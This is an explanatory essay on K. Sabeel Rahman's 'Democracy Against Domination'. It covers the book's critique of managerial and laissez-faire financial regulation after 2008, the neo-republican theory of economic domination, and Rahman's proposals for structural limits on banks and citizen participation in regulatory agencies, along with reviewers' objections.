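# K. Sabeel Rahman's "Democracy Against Domination": economic power and democratic self-government

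## The book and its case against both free markets and expert rule

*Democracy Against Domination* is a book of political theory and law by K. Sabeel Rahman, an American legal scholar who taught at Brooklyn Law School when it came out. Oxford University Press published the hardback in December 2016, though some library catalogues give 2017. The book asks who should make economic policy in a democracy, and its main example is the American response to the 2008 financial crisis. Rahman argues that this response relied too heavily on markets and on experts shielded from politics. He thinks neither addresses the deeper problem of domination, which he defines as being subject to power that one cannot contest or hold to account.

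Rahman's page for the book lists eight chapters. The first is an introduction, and the next two cover the legacy of the New Deal (Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s) and the critique of markets developed earlier, in the Progressive Era (roughly 1880 to 1920). The fourth and fifth chapters present theories of domination and of citizens' capacity to act together. The sixth and seventh apply the theory to financial rules and the agencies that write them, and the eighth discusses freedom in a "New Gilded Age". The book began as Rahman's doctoral dissertation in political science at Harvard, *Governing the Economy* (2013), which made an earlier version of the argument.

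### The crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

Before 2008, American lenders issued many subprime mortgages, home loans to people who would not ordinarily have qualified for one. Financial firms bundled the loans into securities, sold them, then bundled and sold them again. Rahman recounts in the dissertation that dealers defended this practice by saying it spread the risk of default and gave pension funds and other investors a safe asset. When subprime mortgages began to lose value, spreading the risk made things worse because so many investors held a piece of the loans and wanted to sell. This led to a run much like the bank runs of the Depression, except that investors fled short-term instruments that businesses had come to treat as cash, such as money market funds and repo agreements (very short loans secured on securities). Lehman Brothers, one of the largest investment banks in the world, collapsed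 in September 2008. Credit froze, and companies that relied on short-term borrowing could not make payroll.

The regulators had failed too. In a ProMarket article summarising the book, Rahman writes that they had accepted theories of self-correcting financial markets, dismantled older safeguards as inefficient, and failed to keep up with changes in finance. The crisis was therefore a problem for people who trusted markets to correct themselves, and nearly as much of a problem for those who trusted regulators.

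Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act. In his student law-journal Note, *Envisioning the Regulatory State*, Rahman (2011) found that Congress had settled few of the hard questions itself. The act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the heads of the financial regulators, to watch for threats to the whole financial system and identify firms whose failure could bring down others. It extended the authority of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to such firms even if they were not banks. It also gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, new powers over derivatives and credit rating agencies, and set up a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

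More aggressive reformers had wanted the statute to set fixed limits, but it gave regulators options instead. They could cap a firm's debt at fifteen dollars for every dollar of its own capital, and they could break up dangerous firms. By Rahman's reading, either step would require a two-thirds vote by regulators.

The act put checks on this discretion. The new consumer bureau had to analyze the costs and benefits of each major rule, many grants of power required a study first, and auditors and inspectors general would review the agencies' work. Rahman argues that these checks mostly test whether a decision is expert, but he found some provisions that gave outsiders a voice, which he called limited experiments.

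### Managerialism

Managerialism is the book's name for the view that experts shielded from ordinary politics should make economic policy. Rahman traces its prestige to the New Deal, and above all to James Landis, who helped design the SEC and later chaired it. Rahman's dissertation reconstructs the argument Landis made in lectures at Yale in 1938. Landis argued that government has to steer a modern industrial economy because such an economy does not produce an order that serves the public by itself. He thought Congress and the courts lacked the knowledge and the means of deliberation for such complicated work, but that a specialised agency could do it if shielded from day-to-day political pressure. He expected the professionalism of the agency's staff and the openness of its decisions to keep it working for the public. In an article for Brooklyn Law Notes, Rahman quotes Landis's description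 of the regulatory state as "our generation's answer to the inadequacy" of courts and legislatures.

There is some reason to doubt that finance is too difficult for ordinary politics. Process' *A Decisive Influence*, a historical essay on the public's part in financial regulation, recounts that bankers wanted control of the central bank Congress was designing in 1913, and that public hostility kept it under government authority. Farmers' lobbying in the same debate won a promise of cheap agricultural credit. But Landis's argument depends most on its final step, which concerns honesty more than competence. He had to assume that an agency voters cannot easily influence will be just as hard for anyone else to influence.

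Rahman finds the same reasoning in Barack Obama's financial reform. When Obama argued for his proposals at the Cooper Union in New York in April 2010, protesters outside were calling for the prosecution of Wall Street chief executives, some of whom were sitting in the front row, according to the ProMarket article. Obama and the Treasury described the crisis as a problem of excess risk, which had built up through gaps in regulation, poor oversight and reckless business practice. So they proposed more resources, authority and insulation for the Federal Reserve, the SEC and related agencies. The book attributes this to a "faith in professional, technocratic expertise", in a passage quoted in a review by James Kwak, co-author of the banking critique *13 Bankers*.

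Rahman objects first to describing the problem with large banks as excess risk, and then to the remedy. A bank that is too big to fail does create risk, which supervisors can estimate and make the bank hold capital against. But the bank also controls credit that other businesses need, draws high profits from that position, and has grown too large for either competitors or regulators to discipline. An official who starts from excess risk will ask how much capital is enough, but is unlikely to ask whether any private firm should hold such a position. In a 2013 paper, whose abstract appears in Legal History Blog's *Rahman on Financial Reform in Historical Perspective* (2013), Rahman argued that reformers who avoid judging the social value of finance end up fighting proxy battles over which agency has jurisdiction, how far to centralise supervision and how good the experts are.

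The dissertation gives two examples. The first is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which had to work out which firms were too big to fail and, Rahman wrote in 2013, was still struggling to find a formula. The answer depends partly on which harms count, such as stock market losses or the job losses that follow. Economists can estimate both, but someone still has to judge how to weigh one against the other and whom to protect first. Rahman thinks regulators are poorly placed to make that judgment for everyone else. He is right that the question is partly moral, but the council's slowness is weaker evidence of this, since a purely technical problem can also take years.

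His other example is the Volcker Rule, named after the former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, which bans banks from trading for their own account. Congress left the details to the agencies. Financial firms lobbied hard during the drafting and won exceptions that in Rahman's judgment had "neutered" the rule, while consumer groups struggled to be heard. The agencies' distance from voters evidently did not protect them from industry influence. Kwak (2014) likewise described the ban as "repeatedly watered down", and in his review of the book he contrasts the rule's hundreds of pages with the four that Volcker thought sufficient. Neither Rahman nor Kwak measured how much risky trading the exceptions let through, so their criticism rests on the text of the rule and on who shaped it.

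### Laissez-faire and the fear of capture

Rahman rejects laissez-faire, the view that markets largely correct themselves and that government intervention usually does harm, but he examines it more carefully than its opponents usually do. He separates its moral claim from its institutional one. The moral claim is that freedom means the absence of interference, so people should be left to make their own contracts. The institutional claim is that organised interests will take over any concentrated political power and use it for their own ends, whereas a market is too dispersed for anyone to take over.

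In the dissertation, the economist Friedrich Hayek represents this tradition. Hayek argued that no central regulator could collect the knowledge that a market gathers from countless separate choices. He also accepted a large role for the state in managing downturns, building infrastructure and providing social insurance, and he was dismayed when American conservatives read him as an enemy of government as such. The book also treats laissez-faire with respect. Jedidiah Kroncke, reviewing it for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, quotes Rahman's view that laissez-faire combines a "compelling moral account of freedom" with a sophisticated critique of government.

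The institutional warning is about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should oversee. Bribery is only the crudest route. In the ProMarket article Rahman distinguishes several others:

- Regulators depend on firms for the data they need to write and enforce rules ("epistemic capture").
- Markets change faster than rules do, and outdated rules favour the newest and most sophisticated firms ("complexity capture").
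- Regulators and bankers share a social and cultural background, and the oversight softens accordingly ("cultural capture").

This gets worse as officials deal with the same companies year after year and come to "think like the regulated", a phrase from the book that Kevin Carty quotes in his Washington Monthly review.

A managerialist can reasonably answer the moral claim by pointing out that employers and markets coerce people too, so a law that restrains them may leave people freer on balance. The warning about capture is much harder to answer. The whole reason for preferring an insulated agency to a legislature was that special interests would find it harder to corrupt. Evidence of market failure, even on the scale of 2008, does not show that regulators will resist those interests. Promising more expertise and more insulation assumes what the critic denies, that experts left to themselves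 will serve the public. In the dissertation, Rahman calls the position "brittle". Its legitimacy depends on faith in the experts, and citizens who lose that faith have no other stake in the system because they never had a part in it.

From the 1970s, conservatives made this attack on the New Deal agencies. In Rahman's account, liberals responded by relying even more on expertise. They narrowed the purpose of regulation to repairing market failures and defended it as rational, politically neutral and backed by cost-benefit analysis. Kroncke describes this turn to managerialism as a defensive retreat that recast inequality, once a matter of democratic accountability, as a technical problem. According to Carty, if regulators justify a rule by its efficiency, an opponent need only argue that an unregulated market would be more efficient to leave the rule without a defense. The older weakness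 also remained, since regulation still relied on unelected experts whom industry might capture.

Liberals did not always defend New Deal regulation against conservative attack. Democratic majorities in Congress passed the 1980 act that began removing the New Deal's ceilings on the interest banks could pay savers, and Jimmy Carter signed it. Their support fits Rahman's claim that liberals had come to think in terms of efficient markets. But inflation had risen well above the ceilings and was eroding people's savings, so legislators had a practical reason to act whatever their philosophy.

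### How far the diagnosis holds

Carty finds the theory persuasive but thinks it divides its two camps too sharply, and he would rather treat the divide as a spectrum. He points out that the New Deal also produced laws in the older spirit of protecting small business from large. Two of them were meant to shelter small shops from the chains. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricted the special discounts that big buyers could extract from suppliers, and the Miller-Tydings Act of 1937 gave manufacturers more room to set minimum retail prices. Roosevelt's Justice Department also stepped up antitrust enforcement. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banking (deposits and loans) from investment banking (issuing and trading securities). Carty misdescribes where that line ran, but he is right that the act both drew a clear line and created bodies staffed by experts.

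Rahman's earlier article on Glass-Steagall, whose abstract Legal History Blog (2012) reproduced, offers a partial reply. In it, he argued that the important change in 1933 was in the reasons people gave for reform. Earlier reformers had wanted to make concentrated power answerable to the public, while the debate over the act focused on productive economic activity, conflicts of interest and excess speculation. A bright-line rule can therefore rest on managerial reasons, and Rahman thinks such reasons made the later deregulation easier. This preserves the book's distinction by applying it to the justifications for policies instead of the policy tools. But it doesn't account for the chain-store laws, which were justified by a fear of big business, so the book's contrast is too clean as a description of the 1930s. It works better as a claim about which strand of the New Deal lasted, and Carty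 agrees that managerialism won in the end.

The Volcker Rule also belongs somewhere in the middle of Carty's spectrum. It is a ban, but it still lets banks trade on behalf of customers and hedge their own risks. An expert will have to distinguish permitted trades from forbidden ones, and lobbyists will be able to press that expert for favorable decisions.

Legal history raises another difficulty. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major American statutes, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020. It finds that events were unpredictable, that proposals changed substantially on their way through Congress, and that the statutes followed no grand design. If such laws come about this way, it is risky to attribute a single philosophy to Dodd-Frank. In the 2011 Note, Rahman said that he was looking for implicit frameworks and had little to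 say about what legislators intended, a position consistent with the historical evidence. The dissertation goes further and presents the act as the expression of an underlying theory of government, a claim that would need proof that the theory influenced the people who wrote the law.

A simpler explanation is that Wall Street firms may favour broad agency discretion because they expect to dominate the agencies through lobbying, pressure from Congress and the movement of staff between regulators and banks. Kwak tended to assume this before he read Rahman, and he thinks the two accounts may be compatible. They probably are, but it matters how much each one explains. If the firms' interests mostly explain the statute, a better public philosophy would not by itself have produced a different one.

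Some independent evidence supports at least part of Rahman's story. *How culture displaced structural reform* uses content analysis to trace how the crisis was diagnosed in politics, regulation, law and consulting. Calls for structural change in banking were strong at first but lost ground to what the study calls a "managerialist turn". This sense of the word differs somewhat from Rahman's, since the turn was towards reforming the culture inside the banks. The study confirms that structural remedies faded, but it provides less evidence on whether faith in expert regulators was the cause.

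In her review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon accepts that Rahman does not want to do away with experts, but she argues that some economic problems need an answer within days. She cites the emergency measures of 2008 and the stimulus that followed, which would have achieved far less had they come late. Lehman Brothers failed, but the Federal Reserve's rescue of the insurer AIG a day later illustrates her point. Dixon says Rahman raises the question of crises in his introduction but sets it aside. She wonders whether a stronger Federal Reserve is objectionable at all if its new capacity is for true emergencies and not for routine management, though she concedes that people can stretch the definition of "crisis".

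Her objection exposes a gap in Rahman's argument when it comes to emergencies, in which officials decide over a weekend which firms to save and at whose expense. Those are the decisions he would least like insulated experts to make alone. He must either exempt them from public control, which would give up much of his case, or find a form of public control that works at that speed. The objection does not apply to the oversight council's ordinary work, which proceeded over years and left plenty of time for public argument.

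Later developments support the claim that expert rule is brittle. Judge and Awrey (2024), in *The Administrative State, Financial Regulation, and the Case for Commissions*, describe a Supreme Court that is reviving and inventing doctrines to limit what agencies may do, which they find especially alarming for financial regulation. But they do not think defending the present system as it stands is the best response, because the speed and complexity of modern finance also undermine its established procedures.

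## Economic domination and the ideas taken from Brandeis and Dewey

Rahman's case against both free markets and insulated experts depends on an idea of freedom taken from neo-republicanism. Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner developed this school of political philosophy in the 1990s from older republican writing. Neo-republicans define freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power, while laissez-faire relies on the more familiar definition, the absence of interference, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty.

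### The kindly master

Neo-republicans often use the example of a kindly slave master, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry. The law allows this master to whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means non-interference, his slaves have a good deal of it, and a slave who learns to read his moods and please him becomes freer still. Neo-republicans think both conclusions are plainly wrong. In their view, the slave is unfree because the master could interfere at any time, and until the law changes, a kinder master can only make his life easier.

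Interference can be harmful even when it doesn't dominate anyone. A community could regulate its members' lives in minute detail under fair, publicly known rules without dominating them, but few people would want to live there. Neo-republicans disagree about how much non-interference matters in its own right. The moral claim behind laissez-faire still has some force against Rahman, because even a rule that citizens control may take away choices they value.

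In a 2017 article in Contemporary Political Theory that shares the book's title, Rahman applies the idea to the economy and distinguishes two forms of domination. In dyadic domination, one actor dominates another, as when a corporation dominates its workers. In structural domination, a diffuse, decentralised but human-made system, such as the market, dominates individuals. Dyadic domination fits easily into Pettit's theory, but structural domination is more controversial, and Rahman draws on Progressive Era thought to defend it.

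### The Populists, Brandeis and Dewey

According to Kroncke's review for Jotwell, the book opens at the 1892 convention of the People's Party, or Populists, in Omaha, Nebraska. In the dissertation, Rahman writes that the Populists and the urban Progressives who followed them saw finance as the worst part of the new industrial economy. Bankers speculated with other people's savings, grew rich, and used their wealth to influence legislatures. The reformers' remedies ranged from price controls to public ownership of the financial system. Rahman doubts that all of their proposals suit the present, but he takes from them the conviction that ordinary people, once organised, could break the power of these elites.

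Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who advised Woodrow Wilson and joined the Supreme Court in 1916, is Rahman's main source on dyadic domination. In *Other People's Money and How the Bankers Use It*, Brandeis (1913) wrote that investment bankers "control the people through the people's own money". He thought vast inherited fortunes like the Astor family's were regrettable and undemocratic, but no danger to "political or industrial liberty". He thought the bankers were dangerous because they controlled far more money than they owned. Rahman reasons similarly when he objects to treating large banks as a problem of excess risk, because he is also concerned with the power a bank holds over others.

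J. P. Morgan & Co. defended itself to a congressional committee by saying that large transactions required large banks. Brandeis responded in a chapter called "A Curse of Bigness", arguing that the big railroads and industrial trusts Morgan used to justify the concentration of finance had helped create that concentration.

On the Court, Brandeis defended the right of workers to combine against powerful employers. *Brandeis on Democracy* (Strum 1995) reprints his dissent in a case about stonecutters whose union had told them not to work on stone cut by its opponents. The majority held that this unreasonably restrained interstate trade. Brandeis replied that the companies bringing the case shipped 70 percent of the country's cut stone, while the union's 5,000 members were scattered among 150 local branches averaging 33 members. A stonecutter could protect his job only by acting with the others.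 Brandeis was willing to let workers build their own power rather than rely only on officials to restrain the employer.

Rahman draws his account of structural domination from the philosopher John Dewey. As Kroncke explains, Dewey was concerned with how social institutions and practices combine to limit what citizens can do together. People made markets through law and custom and can remake them, but only by acting together, which Dewey doubted a modern public could do. A mill town might lose its work because of decisions by lenders, buyers and rival producers in a dozen other places, and the people hurt by those decisions may never meet. In 1927 Dewey wrote that the "prime difficulty" was to find the means by which "a scattered, mobile and manifold public" could recognise itself. He still held that "the cure for the ailments of democracy is more democracy". He also saw policy as a series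 of experiments from which a community learns, an idea Rahman applies to regulators.

Rahman admits that many Progressives accepted or supported racial exclusion, which is a serious problem for a tradition he recommends for its ideas about democracy. A white majority that shuts Black citizens out of politics holds the kind of unaccountable power that Rahman condemns, and more participation by that majority would not reduce it. His own standard at least explains what these reformers got wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018) discusses the political theorist Melvin Rogers, who doubts that neo-republican theory goes far enough here. He draws on nineteenth-century Black writers such as David Walker and Maria Stewart to argue that legal checks on white Americans' power were necessary but could not repair a culture that regarded Black people as worth less.

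### From domination to democracy

Workers and borrowers may be much better off when a strong regulator restrains domineering employers and stabilizes markets. But if voters cannot hold the regulator accountable, workers and borrowers are still dominated, even if it is honest and capable, because they depend on its continued good will as a slave depends on his master's. In the dissertation, Rahman therefore lists the authority of unaccountable experts as a third threat to citizens' agency, alongside the power of firms and of markets. He concludes that the remedy has to increase democratic agency, the real capacity of citizens to act together and shape the decisions that govern them.

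The regulator is another master only if its power is arbitrary, and neo-republicans define arbitrary power in two ways. On a procedural view, which the philosopher Frank Lovett defends, power is not arbitrary if commonly known rules, procedures or goals reliably control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the Federal Reserve as an example. Congress gave it wide discretion, but this need not make anyone less free if the Federal Reserve is held to a shared understanding of its goals and permitted means. On a democratic view, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly. Rahman needs the democratic view, because a well-run agency with clear goals could pass the procedural test without giving citizens any part in its decisions.

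Even the democratic view does not fully support Rahman's case for citizen participation in regulation. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over Andrea but does not dominate her, because he is acting on her instructions. Congress could likewise instruct an agency, monitor it and overrule it when necessary. This would make experts accountable without requiring citizens to take part.

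Rahman closes the gap in the dissertation with a more demanding idea of freedom. He says that citizens of a democracy are free insofar as they experience "the challenges and rewards of self-governance". Neo-republican freedom requires only the absence of a master, so a person who never attends a public meeting can be fully free. Rahman's version requires people to take part in governing, and those who would rather leave politics to others may reasonably ask why that makes them less free. Dewey gives a better argument for the same conclusion. If a scattered public cannot recognise its common interests, its formal right to control an agency will be of little use, and people may need practice in governing before they can exercise that right.

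Ian Shapiro's *Politics against Domination*, also published in 2016, proposes a more conventional remedy. According to a review by the philosopher Alex Sager, Shapiro relies on competitive elections and majority rule. Pettit favours judicial review, separated powers and supermajority requirements as protections against domination. Shapiro objects on empirical grounds that judges usually share the values of dominant groups, and that veto powers help well-funded interests block change. Dodd-Frank creates such a veto by requiring a two-thirds vote of regulators to break up a dangerous bank.

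Rahman has some sympathy with this distrust of courts. *Domination, Democracy, and Constitutional Political Economy in the New Gilded Age*, an essay drawn from the book manuscript, starts from the Progressives' hostility to the judges behind *Lochner*, the 1905 decision that struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. But Rahman expects less of elections than Shapiro does, because someone who cared about the exceptions to the Volcker Rule had no practical way to vote on them. Shapiro's approach does have the advantage that every vote counts equally, whereas consultations favour people with time and money, as they did with the Volcker Rule. Participation will reduce domination only if its design prevents this bias.

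### One worker in two labour markets

Suppose a machinist lives in a remote town where a single factory does all the hiring. The owner pays her well, keeps the workshop safe and has never dismissed anyone unfairly. Although he does not interfere with her, their relationship is one of dyadic domination, because he could cut her wages or dismiss her tomorrow, and she would have to leave town or go without work.

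A case that came before Brandeis shows that this worry also arises in practice. In the Hitchman Coal case of 1917, a mining company wanted to stop a union from organising its workers. According to Brandeis's dissent in Strum, the union's organiser told the miners that the company was already paying union rates, but that nothing would prevent a later cut unless they united. The company's witnesses said the miners had told them they were satisfied with their conditions. Both the miners and the organiser could be right, because the miners were describing how the company treated them and the organiser was describing what it could do.

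Suppose a dozen other factories open in the machinist's town and compete for her labour. If the owner mistreats her, she can leave. Pettit thinks that in a well-functioning labour market nobody would be at the mercy of a particular master. But every factory may still require the same long shifts and reserve the same right to dismiss her, and a fall in demand may lower wages in all of them at once. She has no single employer to blame, and changing jobs won't help. In Rahman's terms, dyadic domination has weakened, but structural domination remains.

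Dixon's main objection in her Jotwell review applies to this second case. She asks whether Rahman's concept has any limit. If all employees live under domination, so do law professors, and the word no longer picks out the people with the strongest complaint. She thinks the answer depends on which of three evils Rahman has in mind:

- If the evil is inequality, almost every worker suffers domination, because capital generally has the stronger bargaining position. Low-skilled workers suffer it more severely.
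- If it is unfreedom, meaning arbitrary interference, a competitive labour market largely prevents it. An employer who imposes a pointless restriction must pay workers to accept it or lose them, so only restrictions with real economic value survive.
- If it is indignity, domination occurs when employers restrict workers who are not wealthy in ways that threaten basic goods such as rest, privacy and emotional well-being. This makes it very common but not universal.

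Dixon's second reading is the most damaging to Rahman, since it suggests that competition policy could solve most of the problem. It assumes that workers can easily leave their jobs, which is often false for someone with a mortgage or a sick child. It also treats a restriction as acceptable if the employer gains more from it than the worker loses. The machinist might receive extra pay for working under constant surveillance, but she would still have had no say in it. Dixon reports that the book defines domination as arbitrary interference with workers' freedom, but for a neo-republican the capacity to interfere is enough.

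Arnold, in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, replies to the argument from competition. He defines domination as power that is not forced to track the interests of those under it. He accepts that a second employer frees a worker from abuses that only the first would insist on, such as harassment or inhuman hours. But the worker now depends on employers as a group, and each can demand whatever the others demand. All need to make a profit, so all will expect her to follow orders and hand over what she produces. Competition therefore limits employers' power without ending it, and it does nothing about the political influence they get from their wealth.

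Arnold successfully answers the claim that being able to quit abolishes an employer's power, but his answer makes Dixon's worry about limits worse. He argues that workers would remain dominated even with an unconditional income of about $15,000 a year, because most people need a job to live well and not merely to get by. By this standard, almost everyone who works for a living is dominated. Arnold allows for differences of degree, and notes that Google's engineers have much more bargaining power than its janitors. Rahman could accept all of this, but he would then need another principle to decide which cases call for public action.

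O'Shea's *What is Economic Liberty?* offers a narrower definition, on which economic domination exists to the extent that someone can arbitrarily determine whether a person has what she needs to function as an equal citizen in economic life. These needs include food, shelter, medical care, education and protection from exploitation. The definition excludes trivial uses of power, such as a shop owner choosing the colour of the staff uniforms without asking anyone. A worker suffers domination if her only livelihood is a job at one of a handful of local firms, any of which may dismiss her at will, because together those firms control her access to basic goods.

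On this definition, whether the machinist in the competitive town is dominated depends on facts that Arnold treats as secondary. She is still dominated if losing her job would mean losing her home or medical care, but she may not be if she has savings and the state guarantees her basic needs, even though she still takes orders. O'Shea's test is close to Dixon's third reading, and it explains why a well-paid law professor has less to complain about than a warehouse worker. But it requires agreement on what equal citizenship involves, which O'Shea expects to remain contested.

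Rahman's own emphasis on contesting power suggests a further limit on what counts as domination. Of two equally paid workers, only the one with a union and a fair way to challenge dismissal can hold her employer to account. By this test, not every job is a case of domination. The test is harder to apply to the market, because there is no manager to hear a complaint.

### Whether a market can dominate

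Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents, either individuals or organised groups, can dominate. To complain of domination is to complain about other people, so it makes no sense to say that the weather dominates us. On their view, laws and markets give employers power over workers, but it is the employers who dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions warehouses where algorithms assign work and cut the hours of people who fall behind. This case is easy for Pettit and Lovett, since a company installed the software and could switch it off. An industry-wide fall in wages is harder for them, because no one decided on it.

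The political theorist Alex Gourevitch draws an argument for structural domination from the nineteenth-century American labour movement. No employer has power over a worker without property until she takes a job, but she must give some employer that power to earn a living, so she is partly unfree even before she has a particular boss. William Clare Roberts finds a related argument in Marx, that market forces compel even factory owners to do whatever is most profitable or go out of business. This also raises a difficulty for Arnold, who says that competition leaves individual capitalists little discretion over wages and the pace of work. If so, it is odd to describe their decisions as the rule of an arbitrary will, and structural domination seems a better name for what he describes.

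Rafeeq Hasan, in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021), goes further and argues that domination is always by institutions, so labour law, not the boss, dominates the worker. This view helpfully distinguishes a slaveholder from an armed robber. Both can force a victim to obey, but only the slaveholder has a legal and social order behind him. However, the view also implies that the machinist's first employer, who could ruin her on a whim, does not dominate her. Rahman avoids this problem by keeping both forms of domination.

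Rahman counts the market as a source of domination because people made it, unlike the weather. But being made by people is not enough, since people also make traffic jams, which do not dominate the drivers stuck in them. Philosophers disagree about what else is required. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, finds that radical republicans rely heavily on the claim that workers have "no reasonable alternative" to selling their labour, but have left its meaning unclear. O'Shea's definition allows for domination by many agents who never coordinate, provided that their combined power determines whether someone can live as an equal citizen.

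Rahman could also make his point without treating the market as a dominator. Legislatures and courts write and enforce the rules of property, credit and employment, and can change them. People who live under those rules without an effective say in them are subject to the power of identifiable officials, as Pettit's theory requires. This argument would still support Rahman's call for greater democratic agency, and citizens would know whom to hold to account. It works less well for global markets, where the machinist's wages may depend on the laws of countries where she cannot vote.

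## Rahman's proposals: structural limits on finance and citizen power inside agencies

Rahman wants to limit the power of large financial firms and make the officials who regulate them answer to citizens. The book proposes replacing continuous expert supervision of these firms with structural limits, which are rules that restrict what a firm may be or do. It also proposes giving citizens a part in the regulatory agencies' decisions.

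### Fixed limits on banks

In his ProMarket article, Rahman groups several reforms that others had proposed after the 2008 crisis. The simplest is to break up the largest banks, for instance by capping the deposits any one bank may hold. Another is to separate risky activities from ordinary banking, as Glass-Steagall did and as the stricter early versions of the Volcker Rule would have. Some scholars would also treat money market funds and other substitutes for bank deposits like deposits, with the same tight restrictions and public backing. Unlike a size cap, this would have applied directly to the instruments investors fled in 2008.

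The remaining option is public utility regulation, which the book defines as "stringent public oversight, requiring fair pricing and equal access" for firms that provide social necessities (quoted in Dixon's Jotwell review). Progressive Era reformers regulated utilities in many states and cities, and an article in The American Prospect notes that some governments also set up public providers. Businesses need credit and payment services much as households need water, and in *The New Utilities* (2018) Rahman counts finance among the vital services whose providers can control the terms of access.

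Rahman expects fixed limits to be harder to capture than supervision because they leave fewer decisions to influence. A supervisor has to judge a bank's capital, models and new products year after year, mostly with information from the bank. A size cap is mostly debated once, in Congress, and newspapers can report the number under debate. The cap also still applies when banks invent a new kind of security, an advantage that the title of Weber's *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture* reflects.

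Experience with such rules is mixed. In his Washington Monthly review, Carty gives three examples of clear limits:

- the Volcker Rule
- the ban on internet providers discriminating between kinds of content, known as net neutrality
- the old presumption in antitrust law against mergers that gave a company 30 percent of its market

Industry lobbying weakened the first, the Federal Communications Commission repealed the second in 2017, and the third lost its force as free-market scholars changed antitrust thinking. Glass-Steagall lasted longer, but from 1987 the Federal Reserve let bank affiliates do more and more securities business, and in 1999 Congress repealed the separation. Whoever interprets a fixed limit can loosen it, so the limit needs continuing political support. The largest banks have continued to grow, although Omarova and Steele argue that American banking law already contains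 many protections against concentrated financial power, though people usually read them as safety rules.

### One bank under three systems

To use an example that is not from the book, suppose a bank has $3 trillion in assets, holds the savings of forty million people, trades securities, and processes payments for thousands of smaller firms.

Under expert supervision, the Federal Reserve scores a large bank on its size, its complexity and its ties to other firms, and designates it as a bank whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. It then sets an extra capital requirement and tests whether the bank could survive a severe recession. Federal Reserve officials make nearly all of these decisions, and the bank can lobby them over the weights in the score, the assumptions in the test and the definition of capital. Officials may miss a risk that the bank has not noticed or has not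 disclosed, as happened with subprime mortgages. Even if they set the right amount of capital, the bank keeps its power over everyone who depends on it for credit.

Now suppose that Congress bars banks from owning more than $500 billion in assets and gives this one three years to split up. Elected representatives set the limit, and regulators only have to measure the bank's assets and approve its plan. Lobbyists will fight first over the limit, then over what counts as an asset and which banks deserve exemptions.

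A weaker American cap shows why the exemptions matter. Since 1994, federal law has barred most interstate bank acquisitions that would give the buyer more than 10% of the country's deposits, with an exception for buying failing banks. JPMorgan Chase was already over the limit in 2023 when it used this exception to buy First Republic. Regulators needed a buyer within days, which is the kind of emergency that Dixon thinks Rahman neglects.

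A cap can also keep banks small and still fail to prevent a crisis. Six smaller banks that all own the same bad mortgages may collapse together. Silicon Valley Bank had only about $200 billion in assets when it failed in 2023, yet the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading. The better argument for a cap is that it would keep any single bank from having so much power over its customers or Congress.

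Under utility regulation, the bank stays whole but must offer a basic account to anyone, process payments for every qualifying firm on equal terms and charge only approved fees. A commission decides which fees are fair and which firms qualify. It deals with the same bank every year and relies on the bank's own cost figures, so the bank can lobby it continually. The bank might also formally comply while closing its branches in poor neighbourhoods.

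Rahman's argument about capture therefore favours caps and bans, but it counts against utility regulation, which depends on the long relationship between regulator and firm that he distrusts. Carty says corruption and self-dealing have long afflicted American utility regulation. If Rahman wants to keep utility regulation as an option, he needs the second half of his programme, in which people outside the industry watch the regulator.

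### How citizens would take part

Rahman explains the main methods in a 2016 white paper for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. For a citizen jury, officials select a small group of ordinary people at random. Experts brief the jurors, moderators guide their discussion, and the jurors work out a recommendation with officials. A jury is most useful when an agency is still deciding which problems to tackle and which harms matter most. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, for example, could have asked a jury how to weigh job losses against stock market losses.

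A proxy advocate is an official or office that represents a particular group, such as consumers, veterans or farmers, inside the government. While an agency drafts a rule, the advocate supplies evidence and objects to exceptions that would harm the group. Dodd-Frank created such an advocate for investors at the SEC. Rahman also discusses "regulatory public defenders" for groups that cannot afford lobbyists, and an independent public interest council that would audit financial regulators' work. He admits that industry could capture an advocate too, and he relies on an organised group outside the agency to keep up the pressure.

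Participatory budgeting gives citizens a final vote. Residents attend meetings about the process and elect delegates to a budget committee. The delegates draw up proposals with officials and experts, and residents approve or reject them in a referendum. Local governments in New York and Chicago have used the method for discretionary funds in individual districts. It is better suited to choosing which park to repair than to setting rules on bank trading, so it is the least useful of the three for financial regulation.

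Kwak likes the idea of involving ordinary people but does not yet see how non-specialists could contribute to a text as long as the Volcker Rule. The four-page version that Volcker wanted would suit a jury better, since its members could read it and discuss whether a bank with insured deposits should trade for its own profit. Rahman's structural limits would therefore support his proposal for citizen power inside agencies, because citizens can judge a fixed limit more easily than a risk model.

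Rahman (2026) adds in *Participation and Power* that people have more influence if they join at the design stage, before officials have settled most questions. But the lobbying that weakened the Volcker Rule came later, while agencies were writing the exceptions, and by then a jury would probably have disbanded. Opposing a badly drafted exception takes technical knowledge and months of attention, which a proxy advocate with a professional staff could provide.

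Carty notes that large companies control much of the data that public decisions depend on, and that they release it selectively. A jury that sees only what the banks choose to share is as easy to mislead as a regulator. Carty concludes that participation will work only if the government can force companies to hand over data and has experts to explain it. He would also leave drug safety, plane crashes and disease outbreaks largely to specialists.

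Rahman can accept most of this, since he wants to keep experts. Kroncke, in his Jotwell review, says Rahman opposes only the idea that experts alone should decide. In Rahman's system, economists would still estimate how much capital a bank needs to survive a recession, but they would have to explain the estimate to people outside the industry and answer to them for decisions about which losses to prevent first. This deals with the worry that he undervalues expertise, but citizens would still depend on the banks' data. An agency would need the legal power to demand that data before a jury could do much good.

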